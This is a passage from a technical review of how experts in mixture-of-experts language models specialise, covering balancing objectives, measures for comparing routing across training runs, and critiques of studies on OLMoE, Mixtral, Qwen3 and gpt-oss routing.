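Their method had the highest score in 29 of the 33 comparisons with four other balancing methods. The largest improvement partly reflects a weak baseline, since another of those methods already reached 30.1 on GSM8K with DeepSeek-MoE-16B. Simply removing the auxiliary loss also gave better results than using it alone. This is plausible for fine-tuning on a narrow task, where every batch contains similar text, so even global balancing resembles balancing within a micro-batch.

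The experiments cover only short fine-tuning runs of about 550 steps, which train small added matrices instead of updating the full weights. They do not show whether the same objectives would help experts separate when training starts from scratch. The evidence that balancing increased the overlap is also unclear. Guo and colleagues report higher routing variance and better-separated experts with the auxiliary loss than without it, but conclude the opposite in the next sentence.

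Orthogonal outputs are also an imperfect sign of useful specialisation. Two experts may both need to push a hidden state in the same direction, which the penalty discourages. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) criticises one orthogonality loss because the experts can satisfy it by shrinking their outputs to zero. Guo and colleagues' formula has the same weakness, since halving all the outputs cuts the penalty to about a quarter without changing any angle. The task loss opposes this shrinking but may not fully prevent it.

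Trying to make the experts' weights orthogonal has worked less well. In *Geometric Regularization in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a penalty on overlap between weights increased that overlap by up to 114%. The loss improved by 0.9% on one data set and worsened by 0.9% on another. Overlap between the experts' outputs was about 1,000 times as large as overlap between their weights, so experts with very different weights can evidently produce similar outputs. The two kinds of overlap were not significantly correlated over seven measurements.

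Other objectives act on the assignment of tokens. *Function Over Form* (2026) records which tokens each expert has received and penalises pairs of experts with similar records. It accepts some uneven use as a natural result of specialisation. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), which describes attention layers that choose among several components, rewards the mutual information between tokens and experts:

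$$I = H(\bar p) - \overline{H(p)}$$

The entropy $H$ is high for evenly spread weights and low for concentrated ones. $I$ is the entropy of the average routing weights minus the average entropy of the weights for individual tokens. With four experts, $I$ is 0 if every token weights the experts equally or if every token goes to the same expert. It reaches its maximum of $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ when each token puts all its weight on one expert and every expert receives the same number of tokens. Unlike a load statistic, $I$ is therefore low for an undecided router as well as a collapsed one. But an arbitrary fixed rule that sent a quarter of all tokens to each expert would also reach the maximum.

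The gains from such objectives can be small in strong models. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) added two specialisation losses to ordinary load balancing when fine-tuning a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. The HumanEval score rose from 92.1% to 95.7%, which means the model solved six more of the 164 problems. The MMLU score rose from 79.0% to 79.9%, although the score on its humanities questions fell from 75.9% to 75.4%.

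## Whether training finds the right division, and the same one each time

Load balancing and objectives that reward differences between experts are meant to improve the division of labour, but most tests of them measure perplexity or benchmark scores, which can improve for other reasons. Judging the division itself requires separate measures, as well as tasks whose correct division the experimenter knows in advance.

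### Measuring a division of labour

Suppose three training runs that differ only in their seed each produce a layer with two experts and top-1 routing. The table gives invented results for 400 tokens, 100 from each of four kinds of text.

| Text | To expert 1 in run 1 | To expert 1 in run 2 | To expert 1 in run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English law | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| English medicine | 90 | 10 | 10 |
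| French law | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| French medicine | 10 | 90 | 10 |

Each expert receives 200 tokens in all three runs, so a chart of expert load looks the same for each run. But runs 1 and 2 divide the text by language, with the expert numbers swapped, while run 3 divides it by subject.

Mutual information, which *Switching Linear Attention* uses as a training objective, can also measure how closely the choice of expert follows a known category:

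$$I = \sum_{i,c} p(i,c)\,\log\frac{p(i,c)}{p(i)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(i,c)$ is the share of tokens that belong to category $c$ and go to expert $i$. In run 1, the choice of expert has an entropy of 0.693 over all tokens and 0.325 within either language, so its mutual information with language is the difference, 0.368, which is 53% of the maximum. Run 2 gives the same value because it doesn't depend on how the experts are numbered. Run 3 gives 0 for language and 0.368 for subject. A low value may therefore just mean that the researcher tested the wrong category.

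Small samples inflate the measure, because chance alone adds about $(N-1)(C-1)/2n$ for $n$ assignments, $N$ experts and $C$ categories. For 64 experts, 10 categories and 1,000 assignments, that is 0.28, so a careful study repeats the calculation with the category labels shuffled to estimate the contribution of chance.

A simpler measure is the overlap in expert use between two categories. It is the sum, over all experts, of the smaller of the two shares that the categories send to each expert. The overlap between English and French is 0.2 in runs 1 and 2, and 1 in run 3.

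Both measures describe only where the tokens go. To find out what an expert contributes, researchers remove it and see how much the loss rises on each kind of text. If removing expert 2 raises the loss far more on French than on English, expert 2 contributes something on French text that expert 1 can't replace. The size of the rise depends on whether the affected tokens then skip the layer or go to the next-best expert.

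Comparing two runs requires matching their experts first. Let $e_1(x)$ and $e_2(x)$ be the experts that the two runs choose for token $x$, and let $\pi$ be a relabelling of the second run's experts. The agreement over $n$ tokens is

$$A = \max_{\pi}\; \frac1n\,\#\{x : e_1(x) = \pi(e_2(x))\}$$

If the exceptions in each run fall on unrelated tokens, runs 1 and 2 send only 18% of tokens to the same expert number. After relabelling, they agree on 82%, since $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Runs 1 and 3 agree on 50% under either labelling, the same as two unrelated runs would. With many experts, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best relabelling without trying them all.

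### Tasks with a known answer

*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) builds tasks out of explicit rules. In the simplest task, the network receives two random numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the label $c$ of a rule, and has to output $\alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$, with different coefficients for each rule. Other tasks use rules suited to attention layers or to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. The number of experts always equals the number of rules, so in a perfect division each expert handles exactly one rule.

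They compared four designs:

- a single network
- a mixture in which each expert computes its own score from the whole input
- a mixture whose routing depends only on the rule label
- a mixture with the correct assignment set by hand

The learned mixtures used soft routing and trained on the task loss alone. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models, varying the number of rules from 2 to 32, along with the network size, the coefficients and the seed. Every training step used new data, so overfitting can't explain the results.

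Mixtures whose experts were assigned to rules by hand did best in most of the comparisons. Learned mixtures usually beat single networks, though often by a small margin, and with only a few rules the single network did about as well or better. Learned routing matched experts to rules more closely than random routing did, but it used the experts less evenly. As the number of rules grew, the match became worse and the use of experts more uneven. Giving the router only the rule label, with no other input, improved the division only slightly.

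Some of the shortfall may come from the measures. They give a perfect score only when each rule goes entirely to one expert, but soft routing can solve a task while splitting a rule between experts. In the earlier two-input example, training stopped at zero loss with routing weights of 85% and 15%, which give only 40% of the maximum mutual information. The measures can't be the whole explanation, because the hand-set mixtures also had lower errors.

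When there are exactly as many experts as rules, two experts specialising in the same rule also leaves another rule without an expert. If each of 32 experts specialised in a rule at random, about 36% of the rules would have no expert. In the cluster-recovery theorems, spare experts make such gaps unlikely. The figure is only a rough guide to the difficulty, because experts that compete for inputs don't specialise independently.

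Training can still succeed when there are as many experts as clusters. In *On the Benefits of Learning to Route in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Dikkala, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) drew inputs from 64 well-separated Gaussian clusters in 24 dimensions and gave each cluster its own fixed target. With 64 experts and enough data, the test loss fell close to zero, and nearly all the inputs from a cluster went to one expert. When they added 216 dimensions of noise, the share of the router's squared weight on the 24 useful dimensions rose from 10% to 84% during training, or to 90% with weight decay.

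Two differences from the rule tasks probably helped. An input's position identifies its cluster, and every input in a cluster has the same answer, whereas in the rule tasks the two numbers don't indicate which rule applies. Dikkala and colleagues also gave the router a learning rate ten times that of the experts. They explain that in experiments with larger experts, the experts might otherwise overfit before the router found a good division. A faster router had a related effect in the two-input example, where it produced purer specialists.

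The router did much worse when each input was the sum of draws from two clusters, so no single cluster was correct. Dikkala and colleagues measured the effective number of experts each cluster used under the trained router and under a router with shuffled weights. With 128 clusters and 32 experts, both numbers were 3.01. The trained router concentrated its choices, but the comparison provided no evidence that it had found the clusters. Ordinary text is probably closer to this case than to cleanly separated clusters.

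### Modules that could specialise but don't

Two studies by the neuroscientists Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman test how far a network's structure makes its modules specialise without a router. Each network has two modules, and each module sees one handwritten digit. The network must report one digit or the other, depending on whether the two have the same parity (both odd or both even). A module can therefore learn to read its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

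*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) used modules of 100 neurons, with 10,000 possible connections in each direction between them. On two of its three measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of those connections existed. The third measure was based on how many of the weights most useful for recognising each digit lay in each module. It began to rise earlier, but only slightly until the share of connections fell below about 11%.

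Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the test with modules of 25 neurons and a partly new set of measures. For the first measure, they trained a small extra network to read each digit from a module's activity. For the second, they trained such a network on both modules together, then silenced one module and recorded the drop in accuracy. For the third, they checked how similar a module's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed. All three measures showed strong specialisation only when very few connections remained.

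They also tested a variant that is closer to a mixture of experts because both modules see both digits. Module size mattered most there. Specialisation appeared, though more weakly, once a module was too small to recognise both digits by itself. Similarly, uneven use of experts affected the accuracy of Kiselev's digit classifier only when the experts were narrow. Making the two digits strongly correlated prevented the modules from specialising, because either digit could then be largely predicted from the other.

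These experiments have no feedback loop between routing and learning, so they don't predict what a trained router would do. They show that separate modules and a separable task are not enough to produce specialisation. An expert large enough to handle every input is under less pressure to specialise, which is a possible argument for many small experts over a few large ones.

The measures also missed one kind of division. In networks where the modules competed to give the answer, one module often made all the decisions while the other supplied context. The deciding module had to recognise both digits, so it scored as unspecialised, although Béna and Goodman note that the two modules arguably had different roles. Specialisation could also change while the network processed a single pair of digits. Modules with many connections between them started out specialised but lost most of their specialisation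 as soon as they exchanged information.

### The same division under different labels

Because of exchange symmetry, two runs can divide the inputs the same way but number the experts differently, as in Kiselev's two bias sweeps. If the runs divide the inputs differently, for example one by language and the other by subject, renumbering the experts can't make them match.

One way to compare whole runs is to average their weights. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are all the weights of two trained networks, the loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss along the straight line between them exceeds the average of the losses at its ends, weighted by position:

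$$B = \max_{0 \le t \le 1}\Big[ L\big(t\theta_A + (1-t)\theta_B\big) - t L(\theta_A) - (1-t)L(\theta_B)\Big]$$

Two networks are linearly connected if this barrier is close to zero. The two-input example shows why the experts need to be matched before the barrier is measured. One run ends with $c = 1.41$ and $u = 1.76$, and another, with the roles exchanged, ends with $c = -1.41$ and $u = -1.76$. Both have zero loss. Halfway between them, $c$ and $u$ are both zero, so the network always outputs zero and the loss is 0.5. Relabelling the experts in one run makes the two networks identical, which removes the barrier.

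Tran and colleagues developed an algorithm that matches independently trained mixtures by their weights. They tested it on soft routing, top-k routing and designs with a shared expert, using datasets of several sizes and kinds. They report that linear connections exist between such mixtures once the experts are in matching order. So at least some of the apparent difference between runs comes only from how the experts are numbered.

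This result does not establish a repeatable division, because low barriers can also occur when experts are redundant. If every expert in both runs computed the same function, the output would be the same whatever the router did, since the routing weights sum to one. The barrier would then be zero even if the two routers assigned tokens in completely unrelated ways. Only a comparison of assignments on the same tokens can show that two runs divide the work alike.

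Tran and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, two top-k mixtures with the same output must have matching experts, but only on the inputs for which the router selects them. On other inputs, an expert can compute anything without affecting the output. The experts from two runs could therefore match on every token routed to them and still look different if a researcher tested every expert on every token.

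In Nowlan and Hinton's small experiments with ten vowels, one expert always took the four front vowels, so at least that part of the division was repeatable. In the theorems on cluster recovery, the data determine the clusters, and the starting weights determine which expert takes each one. But when language and subject are equally good ways to divide the work, as in the invented legal and medical texts, those theorems don't imply that every seed would choose the same one.

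### When the division settles

Each expert keeps its number within a single run, so checkpoints can be compared without relabelling. The most direct test is to count how many of a fixed set of tokens already go to their final expert at each saved checkpoint. The studies below used less direct measures.

Mouzouni (2026), in *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, examined 20 checkpoints of OLMoE, which has 64 experts in each of 16 layers and selects eight per token. He describes routing as a congestion game, a model in which many players choose among resources that become less attractive as they fill up. The predicted share of tokens $\mu_i$ that goes to expert $i$ satisfies

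$$\mu_i \propto e^{\,q_i - \gamma \mu_i}$$

where $q_i$ is the expert's average router score. The congestion coefficient $\gamma$ is the value that best fits the observed loads. A larger $\gamma$ means that the model uses its experts more evenly than their average scores alone would suggest. The table gives averages over layers for six of the checkpoints. The entropy of the loads is scaled so that 1 means perfectly even use.

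| Training step | Congestion coefficient | Range of average scores | Entropy of loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 13.7 | 4.10 | 0.923 |
| 35,000 | 36.0 | 2.78 | 0.974 |
| 100,000 | 27.2 | 2.41 | 0.970 |
| 400,000 | 26.6 | 2.25 | 0.980 |
| 750,000 | 15.9 | 2.19 | 0.979 |
| Final (about 1.2 million) | 8.5 | 2.24 | 0.974 |

Mouzouni divides this course into a surge, a stable phase and a relaxation. The peak comes after roughly 3% of training. He thinks the router learns to balance first, the experts specialise while the balance holds, and the router can then be more selective.

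The change in $\gamma$ has less effect than its size suggests. For two experts whose average scores differ by one point and whose loads average an even share, the formula gives the favoured expert about 1.9 times the other's load when $\gamma$ peaks and 2.4 times at the end, compared with 2.7 times if $\gamma$ were zero. The entropy hardly changes over the same period.

Nothing in the table measures specialisation. The range of average scores falls in both the early and middle phases, and Mouzouni describes this as experts converging in the early phase and specialising in the middle one. The coefficient $\gamma$ can also be high without any pressure towards balance. Suppose expert 1 scores 6 points above expert 2 on half the tokens and 4 points below it on the other half. Expert 1 leads by one point on average, but top-1 routing still divides the tokens evenly, so the fit would require a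 very large $\gamma$. A rise in $\gamma$ could therefore come from balancing or from a router that distinguishes more sharply between tokens.

The sample is also small, since the measurements for most checkpoints in the table use only 50 short texts totalling 673 tokens, or about 84 assignments per expert in each layer. The rise and fall still exceed the reported sampling error, and three other ways of estimating the average scores gave a similar curve. Twelve of the 16 layers showed the early rise, and ten showed the later decline. In the last four layers, the best-fitting coefficient stayed near zero.

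OpenMoE-8B, an older open model with 32 experts and top-2 routing, gives only partial support. Over six checkpoints, the coefficient was zero up to 600 billion training tokens, 3.3 at 800 billion, 35.6 at one trillion and 27.3 at 1.1 trillion. It peaked near the end of training instead of near the start, so even if the phases are general, their timing varies between models. The decline after the peak appears at only one checkpoint.

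Mouzouni also grouped tokens in the finished OLMoE model into four clusters by their router scores and fitted the expert loads for each cluster separately. This reduced the error on new tokens from 0.199 to 0.140, while predicting perfectly even use gave an error of 0.301. The finished router thus treats groups of tokens differently in a stable way. Since the router's own scores defined the groups, the test can't show that the groups correspond to languages, subjects or any other category.

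Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, followed individual training examples through OLMoE's checkpoints, tracking only those whose loss had already become low and stable. They describe each example by its path, the list of leading experts in every layer, and compare two paths by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Although the loss had settled, the paths of different examples kept growing more alike as training continued, and the experts chosen for one example became more consistent from layer to layer.

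Li and colleagues interpret this as the model replacing separate treatment of each example with shared methods, and they found that both measures tracked later test performance. The result is ambiguous evidence about how the experts divide the work, because paths also become more alike when a router sends everything to the same few experts. In complete collapse, the distance between paths is zero. A division by category would produce short distances within a category and long ones between categories.

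A path also depends on the order of the experts in the list, so two texts that use the same experts with slightly different weights can have different paths. Some of the measured change could therefore come from shifts in weight among the same experts.

Qiu and colleagues changed the range of balancing partway through training, and their results suggested that a router's choices become hard to change within the first tenth of a run. The OLMoE results don't contradict this, because a broad division could form early while its details keep changing for the rest of training. But neither OLMoE study reports how many tokens change experts, so it remains uncertain when the division settles.

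### How much the particular division matters

Whether training finds the right division matters little unless some divisions work better than others. To test whether they do, Dikkala and colleagues froze the router at its random starting weights and trained everything else. The table gives the test loss for several artificial tasks. In the image task, the class of a photograph from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, determines which function the network must apply to a second input. In the sequence tasks, every token comes from one of 32 clusters, each with its own linear function, and the target is the sum over the tokens.

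| Task | Learned router | Frozen router | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 classes | 0.55 | 0.80 | – |
| Sequences of 4 tokens | 0.0016 | 0.0046 | 0.0044 |
| Sequences of 8 tokens | 0.0017 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 |
| Sequences of 16 tokens | 0.0015 | 0.0027 | 0.0015 |
| Sums of two clusters, out of 128 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Learning to route helped in every row, and in two of them the mixture with a frozen router was clearly worse than a single network. Learning helped even with sums of two clusters, where the router showed no sign of having found the clusters, so it must have divided the inputs in some other useful way. With 32 clusters instead of 128, however, a frozen router did just as well as a learned one.

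For the language model, Dikkala and colleagues trained a T5, a Transformer that reads one text and writes another, with three mixture layers and top-2 routing. Surprisingly, the standard-size model predicted the next token almost as accurately with a frozen router (70.27%) as with a learned one (70.34%).

Their explanation is that a frozen router doesn't fix the assignment, because the layers below it continue to train and can learn to shape the hidden states so that the random router sends tokens to suitable experts. A hidden state with 768 dimensions has plenty of room for such signals alongside its other information. When they cut the hidden state to 32 dimensions, the learned router was clearly better, whatever the number of experts. The mixture with the frozen router still beat an ordinary network that used a similar amount of computation, so extra experts help even when the routing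 is poor.

The small model supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because shrinking the hidden state changes much else about a Transformer. But the comparison at standard size shows only that the router doesn't have to learn the division, not that the division is unimportant.

When a fixed rule assigns experts by token identity, the lower layers cannot influence the routing. Dikkala and colleagues cite Clark and colleagues' 2022 study, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, in which this kind of routing improved less with scale than trained routers did. The disadvantage may be small in some layers, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses a fixed rule in its first three. Ahrac and colleagues' running-average router also lost little performance, though its choices still depended on the hidden states.

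A fixed assignment of inputs to experts can even be the best option when the right division is known in advance. Mittal and colleagues found that mixtures with hand-set routing beat those that learned where to send each input. In those tasks, the quality of the division mattered more than whether training had produced it.

### Inputs near a tie

Even a settled router may treat some inputs almost arbitrarily. If two experts score 2.00 and 1.99 on a token, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the choice. Rastegar measures how common such cases are with a quantity he calls boundary mass. Let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap between the highest and second-highest router scores on input $x$. The boundary mass at width $w$ is the probability that a randomly drawn input has a gap no larger than $w$:

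$$\mathrm{BM}(w) = \Pr\big(\Delta(x) \le w\big)$$

Suppose an update changes every score by at most $\delta$. The highest score can fall by at most $\delta$ and the second-highest can rise by at most $\delta$, so the top-1 choice can change only where the gap between them was $2\delta$ or less. The share of inputs that switch experts is therefore at most the boundary mass at $2\delta$.

The boundary mass depends on where the router draws its boundary. Suppose inputs lie on a line in two equal clusters, centred at −3 and +3, each with a standard deviation of 1. Two experts divide the line at a point, and the gap between their scores for an input is its distance from that point. With the boundary at 0, between the clusters, about 0.09% of inputs have a gap of 0.1 or less. With the boundary at 3, through the middle of a cluster, about 4% do. When the data have clear clusters, a division that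 follows them is also more stable.

Rastegar introduced the quantity to compare soft routing with top-1 routing. Under soft routing with $K$ experts and router temperature $\tau$, the combined weight of all experts but the leader is at most $(K-1)e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. If the gap $\Delta$ is five times the temperature, this bound is 0.7% for two experts but 42% for 64, so a large mixture may need wider gaps before soft routing behaves like top-1. He proved that the difference in loss between the two kinds of routing shrinks at least in proportion to the temperature if the experts' outputs are bounded and the boundary mass shrinks in proportion to the boundary's width. A low temperature alone doesn't guarantee a small difference if many inputs lie close to a tie.

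In language models that select several experts, the choice depends on the gap between the scores of the last expert selected and the first one left out. With top-2 selection and scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, for example, that gap is 0.5. Rastegar also defines a stricter version that uses the smallest gap between any two experts. It gives a safe upper limit for top-k routing, though it also counts ties between experts that would never be selected. His numerical checks use synthetic data, so they don't show how many tokens lie near a tie in a real language model.

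Boundary mass can be low even when the division is bad. In a fully collapsed layer, one expert leads by a wide margin on every input, so the boundary mass is close to zero. A high value can also be harmless, for example when tokens switch between two experts that produce the same output.

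## What the experts of trained language models respond to

Expert specialisation could let people understand a network by working out what each expert is for, but only if four claims hold. Each claim can be true even when the next is false.

1. Different kinds of input go to different experts.
2. The inputs that an expert receives share a property people can name.
3. The expert computes something specific to that property.
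4. Removing the expert harms the model on inputs with that property and on little else.

A router might, for example, sort tokens by a numerical feature that has no name, or send all the Spanish text to one expert that processes it just as any other expert would.

### Expert use by subject

Developers usually look for specialisation by running texts from different fields through a finished model and counting how often it selects each expert. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite the reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 as cases in which different fields use markedly different experts. They note that the experts in Mixtral, an older model, show little specialisation, and they suggest, but don't test, that upcycling is the likely cause. This explanation fits the weak specialisation of the exact copies that Nakamura and colleagues trained, but Mixtral's small number of large experts could also be the cause.

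In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite view of Mixtral, concluding that its experts specialise more strongly than those of DeepSeek-MoE or Qwen-MoE. They scored experts on sentiment analysis, general knowledge and school mathematics, multiplying how often the router selects an expert by how certain the router is when it does. But they define the score so that a high value marks a specialist, then treat low values as the mark of one in their discussion. The score also depends on how many experts run. Mixtral selects two of eight, so its average expert runs on 25% of tokens, compared with about 9% in DeepSeek-MoE and 7% in Qwen-MoE. Differences between Mixtral's experts could therefore look larger on the same chart even if its router were no more selective.

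### Experts that run on every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) question whether experts divide text by subject. Their method, CommitteeAudit, sorts the 57 subjects of the MMLU test into nine domains, such as physics, humanities, and law and business. For each domain and layer, it ranks the experts by average routing weight and takes the top $k$, the number the model selects per token. It then compares the domains' sets of experts by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of eight that share seven experts have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78.

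In OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, two domains typically shared nearly all their leading experts, with an average overlap of 0.87. In each layer, one to five experts consistently ranked high in almost every domain. Wang, Xu and colleagues call these experts a standing committee and report that they receive up to 70.5% of the routing weight.

That share is less remarkable than it looks, because it comes from a committee of four experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects six per token, and any four of six equally weighted experts hold 67% of the weight. The study measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts receive the same weight and close to 1 when one receives everything. This measure has a similar problem, because it would be $1 - k/N$ if the same $k$ of $N$ experts always ran with equal weights.

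| Model | Experts selected | Reported Gini coefficient | Value if the same experts always shared the weight equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.947 | 0.938 |

The coefficients therefore add little to the finding that the same experts keep reappearing. Qwen3's higher value is about what selecting 8 of 128 experts would produce, though Wang, Xu and colleagues interpret it as greater dominance in larger pools of experts.

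One possible explanation for the repeated selection is how it was measured. By default, routing was recorded only at the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice questions in a common format end in much the same way, so the hidden state at that token may reflect the task of choosing an answer more than the subject of the question.

Their check on ordinary web text supports this doubt. They ran DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 texts in ten languages, grouped into four domains, and again found small committees. But only eight of the 28 committee members they list across 14 layers also belonged to the same layer's MMLU committee. Random choice would give about one match, so some experts do lead on both kinds of text, but most of the committee members change with the type of text.

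Wang, Xu and colleagues also looked at individual tokens. Question words such as "which" and "suppose", and common words such as "the" and "in", repeatedly went to committee members in several domains. Technical terms went to a wide range of other experts. An expert can therefore respond to an identifiable feature of the text, such as the wording of a question, without specialising in a subject.

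### Similar hidden states receive similar scores

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer a general explanation for both the differences between fields and the shared experts. Since the router is linear, they can put a bound on how much the scores of two tokens differ. For two hidden states $x_a$ and $x_b$ and a router matrix $W$, they prove that

$$\lVert Wx_a - Wx_b\rVert \;\le\; \lVert W\Pi\rVert\;\lVert \Pi(x_a - x_b)\rVert + \lVert W(I-\Pi)(x_a - x_b)\rVert$$

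The projection $\Pi$ keeps only the main directions in the data, which account for most of the hidden states' size and variation. The norm $\lVert W\Pi\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector in those directions. The last term covers the remaining directions and is small if the main ones capture most of the data. The proof splits the difference $x_a - x_b$ into these two parts and applies the triangle inequality. If $\lVert W\Pi\rVert = 3$ and two hidden states differ by 0.1 in the main directions, their score vectors differ by at most 0.3 plus the last term.

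They tested this in the middle layer of five trained models by comparing every pair of tokens within a sample of 16 web texts. The plots formed a triangle because pairs with similar hidden states always had similar scores, while pairs with very different hidden states had either similar or different scores.

The pattern also held for whole texts. Researchers averaged the hidden states within each of 100 general web texts and 100 mathematical texts, then compared these averages with how often each text used each expert. Texts with similar averages used the experts in similar proportions. Two texts from different collections had less similar hidden states than two from the same collection, which would explain why charts of expert use differ between fields.

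They conclude that specialisation comes from the geometry of the hidden states, not from the routing architecture. If so, understanding experts is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which is also an open problem in ordinary networks. It could be harder, because tokens with different hidden states can use the same experts.

Some of the paper's claims go further than this evidence. The abstract calls hidden-state similarity both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but the triangle shows that it isn't necessary. The bound limits differences in scores, but the selection of experts can still change when scores are nearly tied.

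The choice of experts also depends on a word's context. In the first layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the router sent the word "apple" to many of the same experts in everyday text and in computer code, but later layers shared fewer experts between the two. A label such as "handles this word" is therefore more likely to fit an early expert than a late one.

### Solutions to the same problem

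If experts responded to the content of a problem, different solutions to the same problem should use similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran 30 competition mathematics questions, with solutions written by 60 language models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the expert assignments, then compared these sets by Jaccard similarity.

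Solutions to the same question by different writers overlapped by about 60%, as did solutions to different questions by the same writer. Repeated solutions to one question by the same writer overlapped considerably more. The same mixture processed all the texts, so these overlaps don't show whether two separately trained models develop matching experts.

The result is evidence against particular experts corresponding to particular problems. There could still be experts for mathematics in general, because every text in the comparison was a mathematical solution and would have used them. The experts may be following a writer's habits of notation and phrasing, which would still make them interpretable, since people can name those habits.

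### Reading a prompt and generating an answer

Most studies of expert use record routing while the model reads a text. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that this can be a poor predictor of routing while the model writes. They gave Ling-mini, an instruction-tuned model, pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as the concept to explain, the style of explanation or the language of the answer. The model used nearly the same experts while reading both prompts in a pair. During generation, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and routing on the prompts did not predict which pairs would diverge.

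gpt-oss-20b routed a difficult exam question and an unrelated encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon to almost the same experts in its later layers. After the model had generated part of an answer to the question, its routing no longer matched the routing for the passage.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested the effect of pruning experts that seem idle. They counted expert use on a single handwritten paragraph, then kept only the 12 most-used of the 32 experts in each of the last few layers. Pruning up to two layers raised the loss on prompts about four different topics by less than 10%. The loss rose substantially when the text also included generated answers, whether or not the same model had written them.

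The similarity may come from the fixed phrases with which gpt-oss-20b begins its answers. The final layers prepare the next token, so if every answer starts the same way, the hidden states at the end of every prompt may become alike. Consistent with this, a comparable model from Baidu's ERNIE series that doesn't write out its reasoning first showed no such collapse, and removing the standard chat formatting from gpt-oss-20b's input reduced the collapse.

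The same effect could inflate the shared committees found by Wang, Xu and colleagues, who measured routing at the end of a prompt. Measuring it during the generated answers as well would show whether the committee persists when the model generates text about biology or law.

### Whether the router also shapes the hidden states

The bound takes the hidden states as given, but during training the router influences them. A small change in $x$ changes every score, so part of the loss gradient reaches the hidden state through the router:

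$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right|_{\text{through the scores}} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}\, r_i$$

Each training step therefore pushes the layers below towards hidden states that the router will score more usefully. Dikkala and colleagues used the same process to explain their results with a frozen router. If routing partly shapes the geometry of the hidden states, that geometry can't be a separate cause of specialisation.

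Ahrac and colleagues found a match between the router and its experts, but this doesn't establish that the router shaped the hidden states. Their running-average router lost only a little quality, which fits the hidden-state account better.

A direct test would train two models from the same starting weights and block the router's gradient into the hidden states in one of them. If hidden states organise themselves independently of routing, both models should group tokens in much the same way. If the groups were weaker in the model with the blocked gradient, the router must have helped to form them. Another test would train a dense network on the same text and fit a router to its hidden states. If the resulting groups matched those of the mixture-of-experts model, they would depend little on having experts.

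Neither outcome would make the experts uninterpretable. Knowing where a division came from doesn't settle whether people can describe it.

### Describing individual experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that people can describe what most experts do if they look for narrow tasks instead of broad subjects. They first trained simple classifiers on 12 models to detect each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a feature of computer code, from the activity of one to 64 neurons. With only one neuron, the classifiers did much better on experts than on dense networks, and the advantage was larger in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts.

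The comparison favours mixtures in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens. They also reported the best expert in the best layer, and a mixture offers many more candidates than a dense network with one feed-forward part per layer. However, in one comparison between models of similar total size, OLMoE, with about 7 billion weights, beat a dense model from the same family.

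For whole experts, they measured how much an expert changes the hidden state by $p_i \lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, its routing weight times the length of its output. A language model read the 20 passages where this value was largest, together with the words the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. They then tested whether the label could be used to distinguish ten new passages on which the expert was active from ten on which other experts were active. Most labels scored above 0.8 on the F1 measure, which penalises both missed passages and false alarms. Answering "yes" to all 20 would score 0.67, so 0.8 is a moderate result.

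One OLMoE expert responds to chemical endings such as "-amine", and another closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. A Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow operations, some of which occur in only one subject.

They support this by grouping the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measuring how far each expert's preferred output differs from its layer's average. In late layers, the difference is much larger with 5,000 clusters. Some increase is unavoidable, because merging clusters can hide a difference but can't create one. An expert that strongly promotes legal words would also look more distinctive when legal words are split into several clusters.

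The study also tested whether an expert affects the output as its label predicts. The test sentences for 30 OLMoE experts each contained a word that should activate the expert and a later word that the expert should promote. In "the elephant in the room", the second "the" should activate an expert that promotes "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so this mostly confirms that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time, less often than the 87.5% expected from random selection. The cases in which the expert contributed more than any other are better evidence that the label describes its effect.

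### Paths through several layers

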